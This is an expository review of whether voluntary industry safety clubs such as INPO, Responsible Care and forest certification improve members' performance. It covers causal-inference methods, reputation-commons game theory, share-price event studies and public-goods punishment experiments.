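# When industry self-regulatory clubs improve safety: the evidence from nuclear power, chemicals, forestry, mining, offshore drilling and frontier AI

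## What a self-regulatory club is and how its effect is measured

A self-regulatory club is a voluntary association of firms that sets rules of conduct stricter than the law requires and makes following them a condition of membership or of using a label. Such clubs exist in nuclear power, chemicals, forestry, mining and offshore drilling. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made joint safety commitments that resemble an early version of such a club. Some clubs inspect their members, while others let members grade themselves.

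Firms form clubs largely because they share a reputation. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry took the blame. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash surveyed the codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government already saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

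*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) describes a self-regulatory club as a bargain. Members bear the cost of doing more than the law requires, and in return they may use the club's name, which earns them goodwill from customers, regulators and neighbours that non-members cannot claim. The name is valuable only if members follow the rules, so a club needs both demanding standards and what Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, disclosure and penalties. An effective club makes its members perform better than they would have outside it, while a symbolic club gives them the reputation without changing their performance.

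Six cases supply most of the evidence. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has done similar work internationally since 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of environmental, health and safety practice, and the main US trade association requires it of every member. Forest labels certify that timber comes from well-managed land. Environmental groups back the Forest Stewardship Council, and the US forest industry responded by creating the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Mining codes, such as the Canadian industry's Towards Sustainable Mining, cover pollution, relations with local communities and the dams that hold back mine waste. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum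 Institute writes many of the codes, and the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body, has promoted audits of its members' safety management since 2011.

INPO, WANO and the offshore codes exist to prevent accidents, forest labels concern the environment, and Responsible Care and the mining codes cover both. Most of the statistical studies are about pollution and forests, where data are plentiful. A result about tree cover is not direct evidence about the risk of an explosion, but it bears on the more general question of whether firms keep a costly promise when outsiders can barely see what they do.

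### Who joins

Comparing members with non-members, the obvious test of a club's effect, can give badly wrong results. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih explain in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to join may not be random and may be correlated with the outcome under study.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 plants, 50 careful plants have 4 injuries a year each, and 50 careless plants have 10 each. A club forms, and each plant that joins has one fewer injury a year than it would have had otherwise.

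| Who joins | Injuries per member plant | Injuries per non-member plant | Raw difference | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful plants | 3 | 10 | −7 | −1 |
| The careless plants | 9 | 4 | +5 | −1 |

With the same plants and the same club, the raw comparison shows either a triumph or a scandal. The gap between the raw difference and the truth is the selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone joined. Let $Y$ be the outcome and let $D$ equal 1 for members and 0 for the rest. Write $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the results that one plant would have inside and outside the club. Then

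$$E[Y|D{=}1]-E[Y|D{=}0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)|D{=}1]+\big(E[Y(0)|D{=}1]-E[Y(0)|D{=}0]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the club's effect on its members, and the bracketed term is the selection effect. In the first row, −7 = −1 + (4 − 10); in the second, +5 = −1 + (10 − 4). But nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a member, because the member joined.

An analyst also cannot predict the direction of the error. Potoski and Prakash expect credible programmes to attract mostly firms that already did more than the law required, whereas King and Lenox found that dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, describes a similar, older debate about energy-conservation schemes. One side argued that joiners were the people for whom saving energy was cheapest, so the schemes were credited with savings that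 would have happened anyway. The other side argued that joiners might be those who most needed help and would have done less than the non-joiners without it.

Harrison also distinguishes three comparisons that evaluators often confuse. They can measure change since a reference year, relative to what would have happened without the programme, or relative to what another policy, such as regulation, would have achieved. The definition of an effective club uses the second comparison. The first is the easiest to apply, but it overstates the effect of any club that starts while the industry is improving anyway.

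### Three statistical designs

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among members with the change among non-members:

$$\tau=(\bar Y_{\text{members, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{members, before}})-(\bar Y_{\text{others, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{others, before}})$$

In the invented industry, injuries fall from 4 to 3 at the careful plants and stay at 10 at the careless ones, so the estimate is −1 − 0 = −1, which is correct. The estimate is also correct in the other case, because subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any fixed gap between them.

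*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this. The main one is parallel trends, which means that without the club, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. The other two are that firms do not change their behaviour in anticipation of joining, and that one firm's membership does not affect another firm's results.

The parallel-trends assumption fails easily. Suppose a club prevents 1 injury a year at each member plant, while a new law prevents 2 a year at every careless plant, whether or not it is a member, and none at careful plants. If the careless plants joined, members go from 10 injuries to 7 and the others stay at 4, so the estimate is −3, triple the club's true effect. If the careful plants joined, members go from 4 to 3 and the others from 10 to 8, so the estimate is +1 and a useful club looks harmful. Analysts usually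 plot several years of data from before the club to check whether the two trends were parallel. This helps, but it cannot show whether they would have stayed parallel without the club. Analysts can also compare only firms that are similar in characteristics such as size and product, which requires the weaker assumption that trends are parallel among similar firms. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) states this assumption formally.

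A subtler problem is that the estimated effect depends on whether injuries are compared in counts or percentages. If a club does nothing and injuries fall by 10% at every plant in the industry, careless members might go from 10 injuries per plant to 9, and careful non-members from 4 to 3.6. The trends are parallel in percentages, but in counts the club appears to prevent 0.6 injuries per plant. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) cites this dependence on scale in arguing against treating the design as quasi-experimental in general. That warning seems right, and a result that appears in both counts and percentages deserves more trust than one that appears in only one of them.

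The US government's 33/50 programme was not an industry club, but measuring its effect raised the same difficulties. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Releases fell by 55%, and many people, including the agency, called the programme a success. Harrison argues that much of this fall was not due to the programme. The agency counted from 1988, so more than a quarter of the drop came before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995 participants cut their releases by 55%, but non-participants cut theirs by 36%. The 19-point difference amounts to 11% of all releases in 1990. Harrison thinks even that may be too much, because firms already planning deep cuts had a strong incentive to join and take credit for them, and because other regulations forced some of the cuts. Two ozone-depleting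 substances that an international treaty was phasing out made up 27% of the reductions.

Instrumental variables attack selection from another side. The analyst looks for something, the instrument $Z$, that changes a firm's chance of joining but affects its performance in no other way. With an instrument that is either present or absent, the estimate is

$$\tau=\frac{E[Y|Z{=}1]-E[Y|Z{=}0]}{E[D|Z{=}1]-E[D|Z{=}0]}$$

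Suppose 60% of plants with the instrument belong to the club, compared with 20% of plants without it. Plants with the instrument average 6.4 injuries, and plants without it average 6.8. The instrument raises membership by 0.4 and lowers injuries by 0.4, so the effect of membership is −0.4/0.4, or one fewer injury. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* illustrates the logic with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, including a Dow plant in Louisiana, where nobody was pressing for cleaner air.

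The estimate is valid only if the instrument affects pollution solely through membership. If Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and take it to Louisiana, the instrument affects pollution by a second route and the estimate is wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that their method assumes such transfers don't happen. They add that statistical tests can show that an instrument is invalid but can never prove that it is valid. If the instrument barely changes membership, the denominator is close to zero, so even a small error in the numerator can greatly distort the estimate. Even a valid instrument gives the effect only for the firms whose membership it changed, and those firms may not be typical.

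Matching is the most intuitive of the designs. For each member $i$ the analyst finds a non-member $m(i)$ that looked like it before it joined, in size, product, location and past record, and averages the differences over the $N$ members:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(Y_i-Y_{m(i)}\big)$$

Exact matches are hard to find when firms are compared on many characteristics, so analysts often match on the propensity score, which is each firm's estimated probability of joining given its recorded characteristics. The key assumption is that no unrecorded factor affects both joining and performance. This is hard to satisfy in studies of safety. Two plants may have the same product, age and payroll, but only one may have a manager who worries about corroded pipes, and that manager is likely both to favour joining the club and to replace the pipes.

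Matching also requires non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt the programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Nuclear power is the clearest example.

The estimated effect of a club can depend heavily on the study design. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied two designs to Responsible Care. Instrumental variables gave an estimate of 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, and matching gave 0.66 fewer. Both estimates favour the club, but the first is more than four times the second, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

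### Spillovers to non-members

All three designs treat non-members as a picture of life without the club. They stop being one as soon as the club changes them too. Non-members may copy a published code, hire a member's safety manager, or come under pressure because customers now expect more of everyone. What the analyst then measures is

$$\text{effect on members}-\text{effect on non-members}$$

If a club prevents 3 injuries at each member plant and its example prevents 2 at each non-member plant, comparing the two groups shows a benefit of only 1 injury per plant. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that once useful information has spread, it may be impossible to find any difference between participants and non-participants, even after a successful programme. The comparison can also overstate the benefit. If members hand their most dangerous work to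 contractors outside the club, members' recorded injuries fall and non-members' rise, so the comparison counts the transfer twice.

Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, therefore distinguish the effect of participating in a programme from the effect of the programme's existence. Using data from 33/50, they show that an evaluation that ignores spillovers can significantly underestimate the programme's effect. Self-selection suggests that the true figure is lower than Harrison's 11%, while spillovers suggest that it is higher, and simply comparing participants with non-participants cannot show which error is larger. Matisoff (2015) adds that the two-stage models common in this field may over-control, removing as "selection" some of the mechanisms through which a programme works.

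This is a fair objection to reading every null result as a failure, but it is a weak defence of any particular club, because a club that changed nobody would also show no gap between members and non-members. That defence needs separate evidence that non-members learned something from the club.

### Choosing what to count

Whether a club appears to work also depends on which outcome is measured, and no single measure can represent overall performance. In the study of accidents, Responsible Care appears to be protective. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% in the same industry over the same years. Both results may be true, since a firm can spend on preventing explosions while neglecting routine emissions.

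Emissions are a useful measure because US law requires plants to report them whether or not they belong to a club. But the weight of on-site releases reported to Canada's equivalent inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, while Harrison and a colleague found a 9% rise after adjusting for toxicity. Firms also prepare their own reports and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in estimation method can make a plant appear cleaner even if its releases haven't fallen.

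Injuries are common enough to count and matter in their own right. But falls and burns share few causes with blowouts and reactor accidents, so a firm can reduce its injury rate while its larger hazards grow. The count also depends on the threshold for reporting. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran of their accident research, gives the US reporting rule of the time as at least one death or three hospitalisations, so a gas release that killed no one and sent two people to hospital did not have to be reported.

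Near misses, events that could have ended in an accident but did not, are more frequent and more closely related to the danger. But their count is an unreliable measure of safety, because it rises when a club persuades workers to speak up and falls when its members punish workers for bad news.

The easiest thing to count is paper conformity, meaning whether a firm has the required plans, committees and procedures. Responsible Care's early codes required little else. They called for continuing reductions in waste without setting a level, and King and Lenox observe that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Evaluators often use such measures because nothing better exists. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring.

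### Too few disasters to count

Disasters would be the natural measure of a club's effect in the most dangerous industries. But even in chemicals, King and Lenox did not use accidents as a measure, because they considered them too rare to reveal much about a firm.

Suppose an industry has one disaster every 30 years on average, and a new club either halves that rate or has no effect. If disasters occur independently, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the expected number. The chance of no disasters in the club's first 30 years is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, if the club halves the rate, and $e^{-1}$, or 37%, if it has no effect. Someone who started at even odds between the two should be only 62% confident that the club works after 30 years without a disaster. If there were one disaster in that time, their confidence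 should fall to 45%.

Conventional statistical proof would take even longer. At the old rate, the chance of having no disasters falls below 5% only after 90 years, and a club that had halved the risk would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one. A test with roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the halving would need 600 years of data, long enough for about 20 disasters at the old rate.

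The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the old rate as known. With only one disaster in 30 years of records, the usual 95% range for the true rate runs from about one in 1,200 years to one in 5 years. So neither a long period without a disaster nor a single catastrophe is, by itself, strong evidence about whether a club lowered the risk.

Mid-sized chemical accidents are frequent enough to analyze statistically. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran equate their 2.99 fewer accidents with a 69.3% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 4.3 a year per 100 plants. Catastrophes are much rarer, so researchers have to count precursors such as leaks, unplanned reactor shutdowns and failed safety valves, and assume that fewer precursors mean fewer catastrophes. That assumption is reasonable, but with so few catastrophes it is as hard to check as a club's effect on the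 catastrophes themselves.

### Case studies, inquiries and audits

A regression can estimate how much members changed on average, but it seldom shows why. Case studies can, because the researcher sits in on meetings and reads letters between a club and its members. For instance, King and Lenox mention that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Two events would be easy to miss in a statistical table, yet members' knowledge that INPO could do this may explain much of its influence over them. But a case study lacks $Y(0)$, the outcome at the same plant without the club. It also depends on insiders who have their own interests. Harrison notes that firms hoping to avoid regulation have reason to persuade officials that they would keep behaving well unprompted.

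Disaster inquiries often have legal powers to obtain documents and testimony. They can establish whether a written rule existed, whether anyone followed it on the day, and whether the club had seen warnings. But they study only the disasters that happened, so a club could prevent nine disasters in ten and still be the subject of many damning reports.

Unlike inquiries, audits cover ordinary sites in ordinary years, but they are limited in scope. Harrison describes Canadian audits of Responsible Care that checked whether every element of the management system was in place but did not examine the plant's environmental performance. Passing such an audit is evidence of conformity, but it does not show whether conformity makes a plant safer.

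### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

For the claim that a club made its members perform better, a reasonable order runs from strongest to weakest:

1. Experiments that assign some feature of a club at random, such as who pays the auditor. They deal with selection directly, though they test parts of clubs and hardly ever a whole one.
2. Difference-in-differences or instrumental-variable studies that use data the club does not control, show the record from before it began, and reach similar answers by more than one method.
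3. Matching alone, or difference-in-differences with no evidence on earlier trends.
4. Case studies and inquiries that trace a particular decision to a club's rule or inspection.
5. Raw comparisons, totals since a reference year, audit pass rates and the club's own reports.

The ranking of evidence depends on the claim. To show that a club failed at a particular plant, an inquiry with access to the maintenance logs is better than any regression. In nuclear power, almost every operator belongs to a club and disasters are very rare, so the second and third kinds of evidence are mostly unavailable. The argument for INPO and WANO therefore has to rest on case studies and plant records of less serious events.

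## Shared reputation, free riding and adverse selection: theory and share-price tests

Competitors have little obvious reason to pay for one another's safety, except that they share a reputation. King, Lenox and Barnett, in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002), compared an industry's reputation to a common pasture, which every firm uses and any firm can spoil. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain that such a commons exists whenever one firm's conduct changes how people judge another. This would not happen if people could judge each firm by its own record.

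Governments and insurers can also punish a whole industry for what some of its firms did. The US government could not work out which companies had filled which toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. After Bhopal, insurers became wary of anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public. INPO's founding chairman said of nuclear operators after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

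Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that a careful firm would gain much by publishing its own safety record. Outsiders cannot tell whether the record is good without figures from competitors, and activists may even target the firm because it is now the easiest to scrutinise.

### A game with ten firms

Suppose ten identical firms each run one hazardous plant. Each plant has a 3% chance of a serious accident in a year, and precautions costing $5 million a year cut that to 1%. The public blames the whole industry for any accident, so each accident costs every firm $100 million.

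One firm's precautions save each firm 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year, for an industry total of $20 million. But the firm that takes them spends $5 million and saves only $2 million itself.

| Other firms taking precautions | Yearly cost to a firm that takes them ($m) | Yearly cost to a firm that does not ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 | 23 | 20 |
| 9 | 15 | 12 |

Whatever the others do, each firm saves $3 million by free riding, which means enjoying the industry's better name without paying for the improvement. So nobody takes precautions and each firm loses $30 million a year, although each would lose only $15 million if all of them did. In general, if precautions cost $c$ and lower the chance of an accident by $p$, and each of $n$ firms loses $L$ per accident, free riding wins whenever

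$$pL < c < npL$$

Even without a club, a firm gains from taking precautions if they cost less than $2 million or if the public can identify which firm had an accident. In the second case, the whole $1 billion loss would fall on that firm, so precautions would save each firm $20 million a year and all ten would take them. Firms that share a reputation therefore have reason to want a club, but also to shirk once they have joined.

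A penalty changes the result if it costs a shirker more than $3 million a year on average. If audits catch half of all shirkers, the penalty has to exceed $6 million. If members grade themselves and the club catches only one shirker in ten, it has to exceed $30 million. But members can resign, so membership must be worth at least $3 million a year in benefits that outsiders don't get, such as cheaper insurance or contracts with customers who insist on it. If membership is worth less than that, a heavier penalty will make firms resign instead of comply.

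One very large firm can solve part of the problem alone. Suppose each firm still has one plant, but one firm has 55% of the industry's sales, the other nine have 5% each, and they bear the $1 billion loss in those proportions. Precautions at the large firm's plant now save it $11 million a year, so it takes them. A small firm does not, because precautions at its plant save it only $1 million a year. But those precautions would also save the large firm $11 million a year, so the large firm would gain by paying the full $5 million cost at each of the nine small plants.

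Chemicals, oil and forestry all have self-regulatory clubs, and Nash observes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a few very large firms dominate these industries. Nash adds that the public holds these firms responsible for the whole industry and that they can afford the fixed costs of developing a code.

Even identical firms may cooperate if they fear that the club will collapse. If three of the ten firms take precautions, each spends $5 million and saves $6 million, leaving it $1 million better off than with no club. If each believes that its departure would end the club, all three stay, and the other seven gain $6 million each without spending anything. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson with this logic. A small club is then possible, but seven of the ten plants remain as dangerous as before.

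### Joining without improving

In the game, everyone knows who took precautions, but a firm can join a real club, use its name and change nothing. Lenox compares membership to insurance. A company with a poor record can point out in court that it follows the same practices as everyone else, which helps to show that it wasn't wilfully negligent. This protection is most valuable to the firms most likely to need it, so a club that doesn't screen applicants tends to attract poor performers, a problem called adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after firms join, when members take less care because they are protected and outsiders can't see what they do. Screening can keep out poor performers, but only continuing checks can stop good performers from becoming less careful.

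Lenox sorts firms into four groups:

| | Outside the club | In the club |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Loner | Leader |
| Does not improve | Free rider | Laggard |

In Responsible Care, the leaders were large companies that concentrated on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. The free riders were mostly small or made few chemicals. Laggards tended to be dirtier firms from dirtier parts of the industry, which fits King and Lenox's finding about who joined. Loners may stay out because laggards are members. Laggards also make the club's name less valuable to the leaders, and Lenox thinks the most practical remedy is to expel firms that don't comply.

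Barnett and King explain that a club's name can separate good firms from bad ones only if joining costs poor performers more than it is worth to them but is still worthwhile for good performers. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and customers or neighbours need some way to reward individual firms. Almost by definition, a club whose members grade themselves does not meet these conditions.

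### Do norms suffice without penalties?

Some sociologists and legal scholars, including Braithwaite, Gunningham and Rees, are more hopeful about informal pressure. They argue that shaming and frequent contact between managers can change what firms value, so that members come to follow the rules because their peers expect it. Potoski and Prakash add that some firms break the rules because they lack staff or knowledge. This is most likely among small companies that joined because a customer pressed them to, and these companies need training more than fines.

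The theory of penalties is hard to apply to modern companies, because some of its best examples of enforcement would be illegal for them. Lenox mentions New England lobster communities where fishermen cut the trap buoys of anyone who overfished. US law forbids companies to destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law forbids them to organise a boycott. This leaves expulsion as the main formal penalty.

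Responsible Care's early years are weaker evidence against informal pressure than they look. Lenox argues that they count against it because the club had little else and still attracted dirtier firms. But Nash reports that at first only a consultant knew how much progress each member had made, and peers cannot shame a firm whose record they have never seen. In 1996 the association began giving the names of lagging members to a committee of its board, and staff and board members urged those firms to do more. Some reportedly resigned. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. The resignations suggest that shame, like a fine, works only on firms that want to stay in the association.

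Good examples don't always spread by themselves either. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, in which Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to do similar projects, and none accepted. In laboratory experiments, researchers can add or remove penalties while holding everything else fixed, so they can test the rival views more directly.

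### Strict rules and strong swords

Potoski and Prakash base their theory on club goods. Many people can enjoy a club good, such as a golf course, at once, but its provider can exclude those who don't pay. The right to use a club's name is a club good, unlike an industry's general reputation, which non-members enjoy too. The club can therefore use that right to reward firms that contribute instead of free riding.

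In the theory, the strictness of the rules and the strength of the "swords" are separate choices. Strict rules with weak swords look impressive on paper but invite shirking, while lenient rules with strong swords produce small but reliable improvements. In Nash's examples, the US textile industry's code asked members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, while the chemical distributors' code required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

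Both choices affect how many firms join. Stricter rules raise the reward per member but cost more to meet, so fewer firms find them worthwhile. More members make the name better known, but a club that everyone has joined does little to identify the best firms. Some programmes address this with grades, such as the silver, gold and platinum levels of the LEED label for buildings. Members also have to trust the sponsor, which may quietly dilute the rules once the name is established, or tighten them once members have spent too much to leave.

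When the aim is to prevent disasters, this theory is in tension with the idea of a shared reputation. A label can distinguish good firms only if some firms stay outside the club. But if an accident at any plant harms every firm, members should most want to bring in the dangerous plants outside the club. Once every firm has joined, membership no longer distinguishes any of them, so a safety club needs another source of pressure, such as insurers, regulators or members' fear of one another's accidents.

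Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and having it audited by an outsider cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. They compared certified and uncertified facilities among about 3,700 regulated under the US Clean Air Act, accounting for past compliance and the decision to join. They found that certified facilities complied with regulations better than they would have without joining. Firms with poor records could join, so regular outside audits may have mattered more here than screening applicants. Compliance is a weak test of such a club, however, because its members are supposed to do more than the law requires.

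In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) built a formal model of the theory and used it to ask who should sponsor a club. In the model, a government that cannot control the club's size may do best to leave sponsorship to industry if monitoring is perfect and the benefits to the public are small enough. But *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, concludes that most lack the monitoring and enforcement needed to be as effective as they could be.

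### Improving to head off regulation

Firms may also improve because they fear regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to bear the cost of organising a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard.

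The main result is that firms can prevent the campaign by making just enough voluntary improvements that it is not worth organising. Suppose regulation would be worth $10 million to citizens and a campaign would cost them $4 million. They would gain $6 million by organising, so voluntary improvements worth $6 million to them are enough to stop them. If the campaign costs only $2 million, firms have to offer improvements worth $8 million. If it costs more than $10 million, they need to offer nothing. Voluntary improvement therefore grows with the threat of regulation, until preventing regulation would cost firms more than being regulated.

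The bargain can leave both sides better off, because citizens get at least what a campaign would have brought them and nobody spends money on lobbying. For this to happen, citizens must be able to see what firms have done, and the improvement must last after the threat has passed. A new scrubber on a chimney meets those conditions much better than a promise to manage risk carefully. Avoiding regulation also benefits every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing, so the problem of the ten firms applies here too.

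Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that toxic releases fell more in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms in states with larger environmentalist constituencies were more likely to join the government's 33/50 programme. Both results fit the model, though firms in such states may also be responding to greener customers and employees.

### How accidents moved rivals' share prices

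If firms share a reputation, one firm's accident should lower the share prices of others. Barnett and King cite several early studies that found this. When a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average, and General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

Their own study asks whether the effect grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care. It covers 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. A newspaper search turned up 359 possible accidents, of which 92 remained after Barnett and King removed irrelevant events, accidents that hurt nobody, cases mixed up with other company news, and Bhopal itself. For each firm they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, using roughly a year of earlier prices. The abnormal return of firm $i$ on day $t$ is the part of its return that the market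 does not explain:

$$AR_{it}=R_{it}-(a_i+\beta_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on the firm's shares, $R_{mt}$ is the market's return, and $a_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe the firm's usual relation to the market. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market ($\beta_i=1.2$, $a_i=0$) and falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −1.7%. Barnett and King added up these abnormal returns over the five days after each accident.

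The firms that had the accidents lost 1.01% on average. For other firms in the same line of business, the loss after an average accident, with about 3.5 injuries, depended on the period:

| Period | Loss to other firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

Next they examined whose accidents had become less harmful to other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the chemical trade association lowered other firms' share prices by 0.81 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Responsible Care was associated with a 1.08-point reduction in the harm from members' accidents. Once the analysis included this, the general improvement after 1989 shrank to 0.27 points and was no longer statistically significant. Members got no more protection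 from other firms' accidents than non-members did, so the club's benefit went to the whole industry, including free riders.

The pattern fits the theory of a shared reputation, and the result for members' accidents holds after controlling for each year. But the evidence is thinner than a sample of 30,751 pairs of firms and accidents would suggest. The number of accidents matters more, because every firm's return after a given accident reflects the same few days of news. Only 4% of the pairs come from before Bhopal, so the estimate for that period must rest on a handful of accidents. Other things also changed in the late 1980s. For example, compulsory reporting of toxic releases began in 1987. Barnett and King did test whether the effect merely faded as Bhopal receded, and found no significant sign that it had.

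Brown, Corbet and colleagues later studied a set of US chemical incidents and found that direct competitors' shares lost substantial value. This supports the idea that chemical companies share a reputation, but it also makes it less likely that Responsible Care permanently removed the problem.

### Who gains and who joins

If non-members benefit too, why any firm joins is a puzzle. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), Lenox used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare two explanations. Firms might join for a benefit that only participants receive, or to sustain an institution that helps everyone. He found evidence for the second. This agrees with Barnett and King's result and fits the numerical game, both for the large firm and for the three that stay for fear of collapse. It also implies that a club can depend heavily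 on a few companies, and Lenox thought Responsible Care would probably collapse if its leaders left.

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. According to Lenox's summary, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful ones had no such history.

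Nash reports that the chemical distributors' association suspended several companies that missed a 1992 deadline for assessing themselves. In 1995 it ended the membership of three that refused to take part in an outside check of their policies, and after it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it ended nine more memberships for refusal. The chemical manufacturers' association, by contrast, maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

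The comparison supports the theory of penalties, but four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion. The distributors also faced pressure from customers and suppliers. Manufacturers were already sending their own inspectors to distributors' sites, and many distributors wanted a single outside audit to replace these visits. A distributor that left the club risked losing business. That pressure could explain both the strict rules and the quality of the members. It would also make expulsion a serious threat, which it isn't for a firm whose customers don't care about membership.

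### What share prices cannot show

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they can show that one firm's accident threatens another's profits and that this threat changed over time. They are weak evidence of how safe the plants are. Barnett and King measured the loss to other firms per accident, which could fall to zero even while the number of accidents doubled. Share prices also leave out harm to workers and neighbours, except where investors expect companies to pay for it.

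Investors may have become calmer after 1989 because plants were safer, because the industry lobbied better, or because neighbours who had toured a plant were less alarmed when something went wrong. Barnett and King think communication helped, whether or not members' performance improved. Responsible Care's first element required companies to tell communities about risks, and members gave thousands of plant tours. But Barnett and King did not measure how much each firm communicated, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

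A club that is good at reassuring the public could weaken the financial case for safety. If public relations cut the cost of an accident in the ten-firm game from $100 million to $20 million per firm, one firm's precautions would save the whole industry only $4 million a year, less than the $5 million they cost. Shareholders would be better off, but the firms would no longer have a financial reason to take these precautions, even if they could enforce an agreement perfectly.

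## Experiments on sanctions, auditors and inspectors

Researchers have run controlled experiments on some of what industry clubs do, such as punishing members that shirk, auditing their reports and inspecting their sites. No researcher has randomly assigned firms to a club, and such a trial may never happen, because clubs are few and firms choose whether to join.

### Punishment among equals

Economists usually study free riding in the laboratory with a public-goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common project. Each token given paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a player who gave $g_i$ tokens earned

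$$\pi_i=20-g_i+0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4}g_j$$

Each player earned 20 tokens if nobody gave anything and 32 if everyone gave everything, but a single free rider among three full contributors earned 44. The incentive to free-ride is the same as in the ten-firm game, where a firm that spent $5 million on precautions got back $2 million, or $0.40 per dollar.

Players had ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment, in which they saw what each of the others had given and could then pay to reduce their earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took everything. If all players cared only about money, nobody would pay to punish, and the option would change nothing. In fact it changed a great deal, both in groups that stayed together and in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every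 round:

| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When the version with punishment came second, contributions jumped in its first round, before anyone had been punished, so the threat alone had an effect. Players mostly punished low contributors. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for that round.

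This is good evidence that people will pay to punish free riders, and that free riders respond. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the players learned exactly what everyone had given, at no cost, whereas in Responsible Care's early years only a consultant knew how members were doing. A manager who answers to shareholders may also be less willing to spend money punishing a competitor than an annoyed student is to punish another player.

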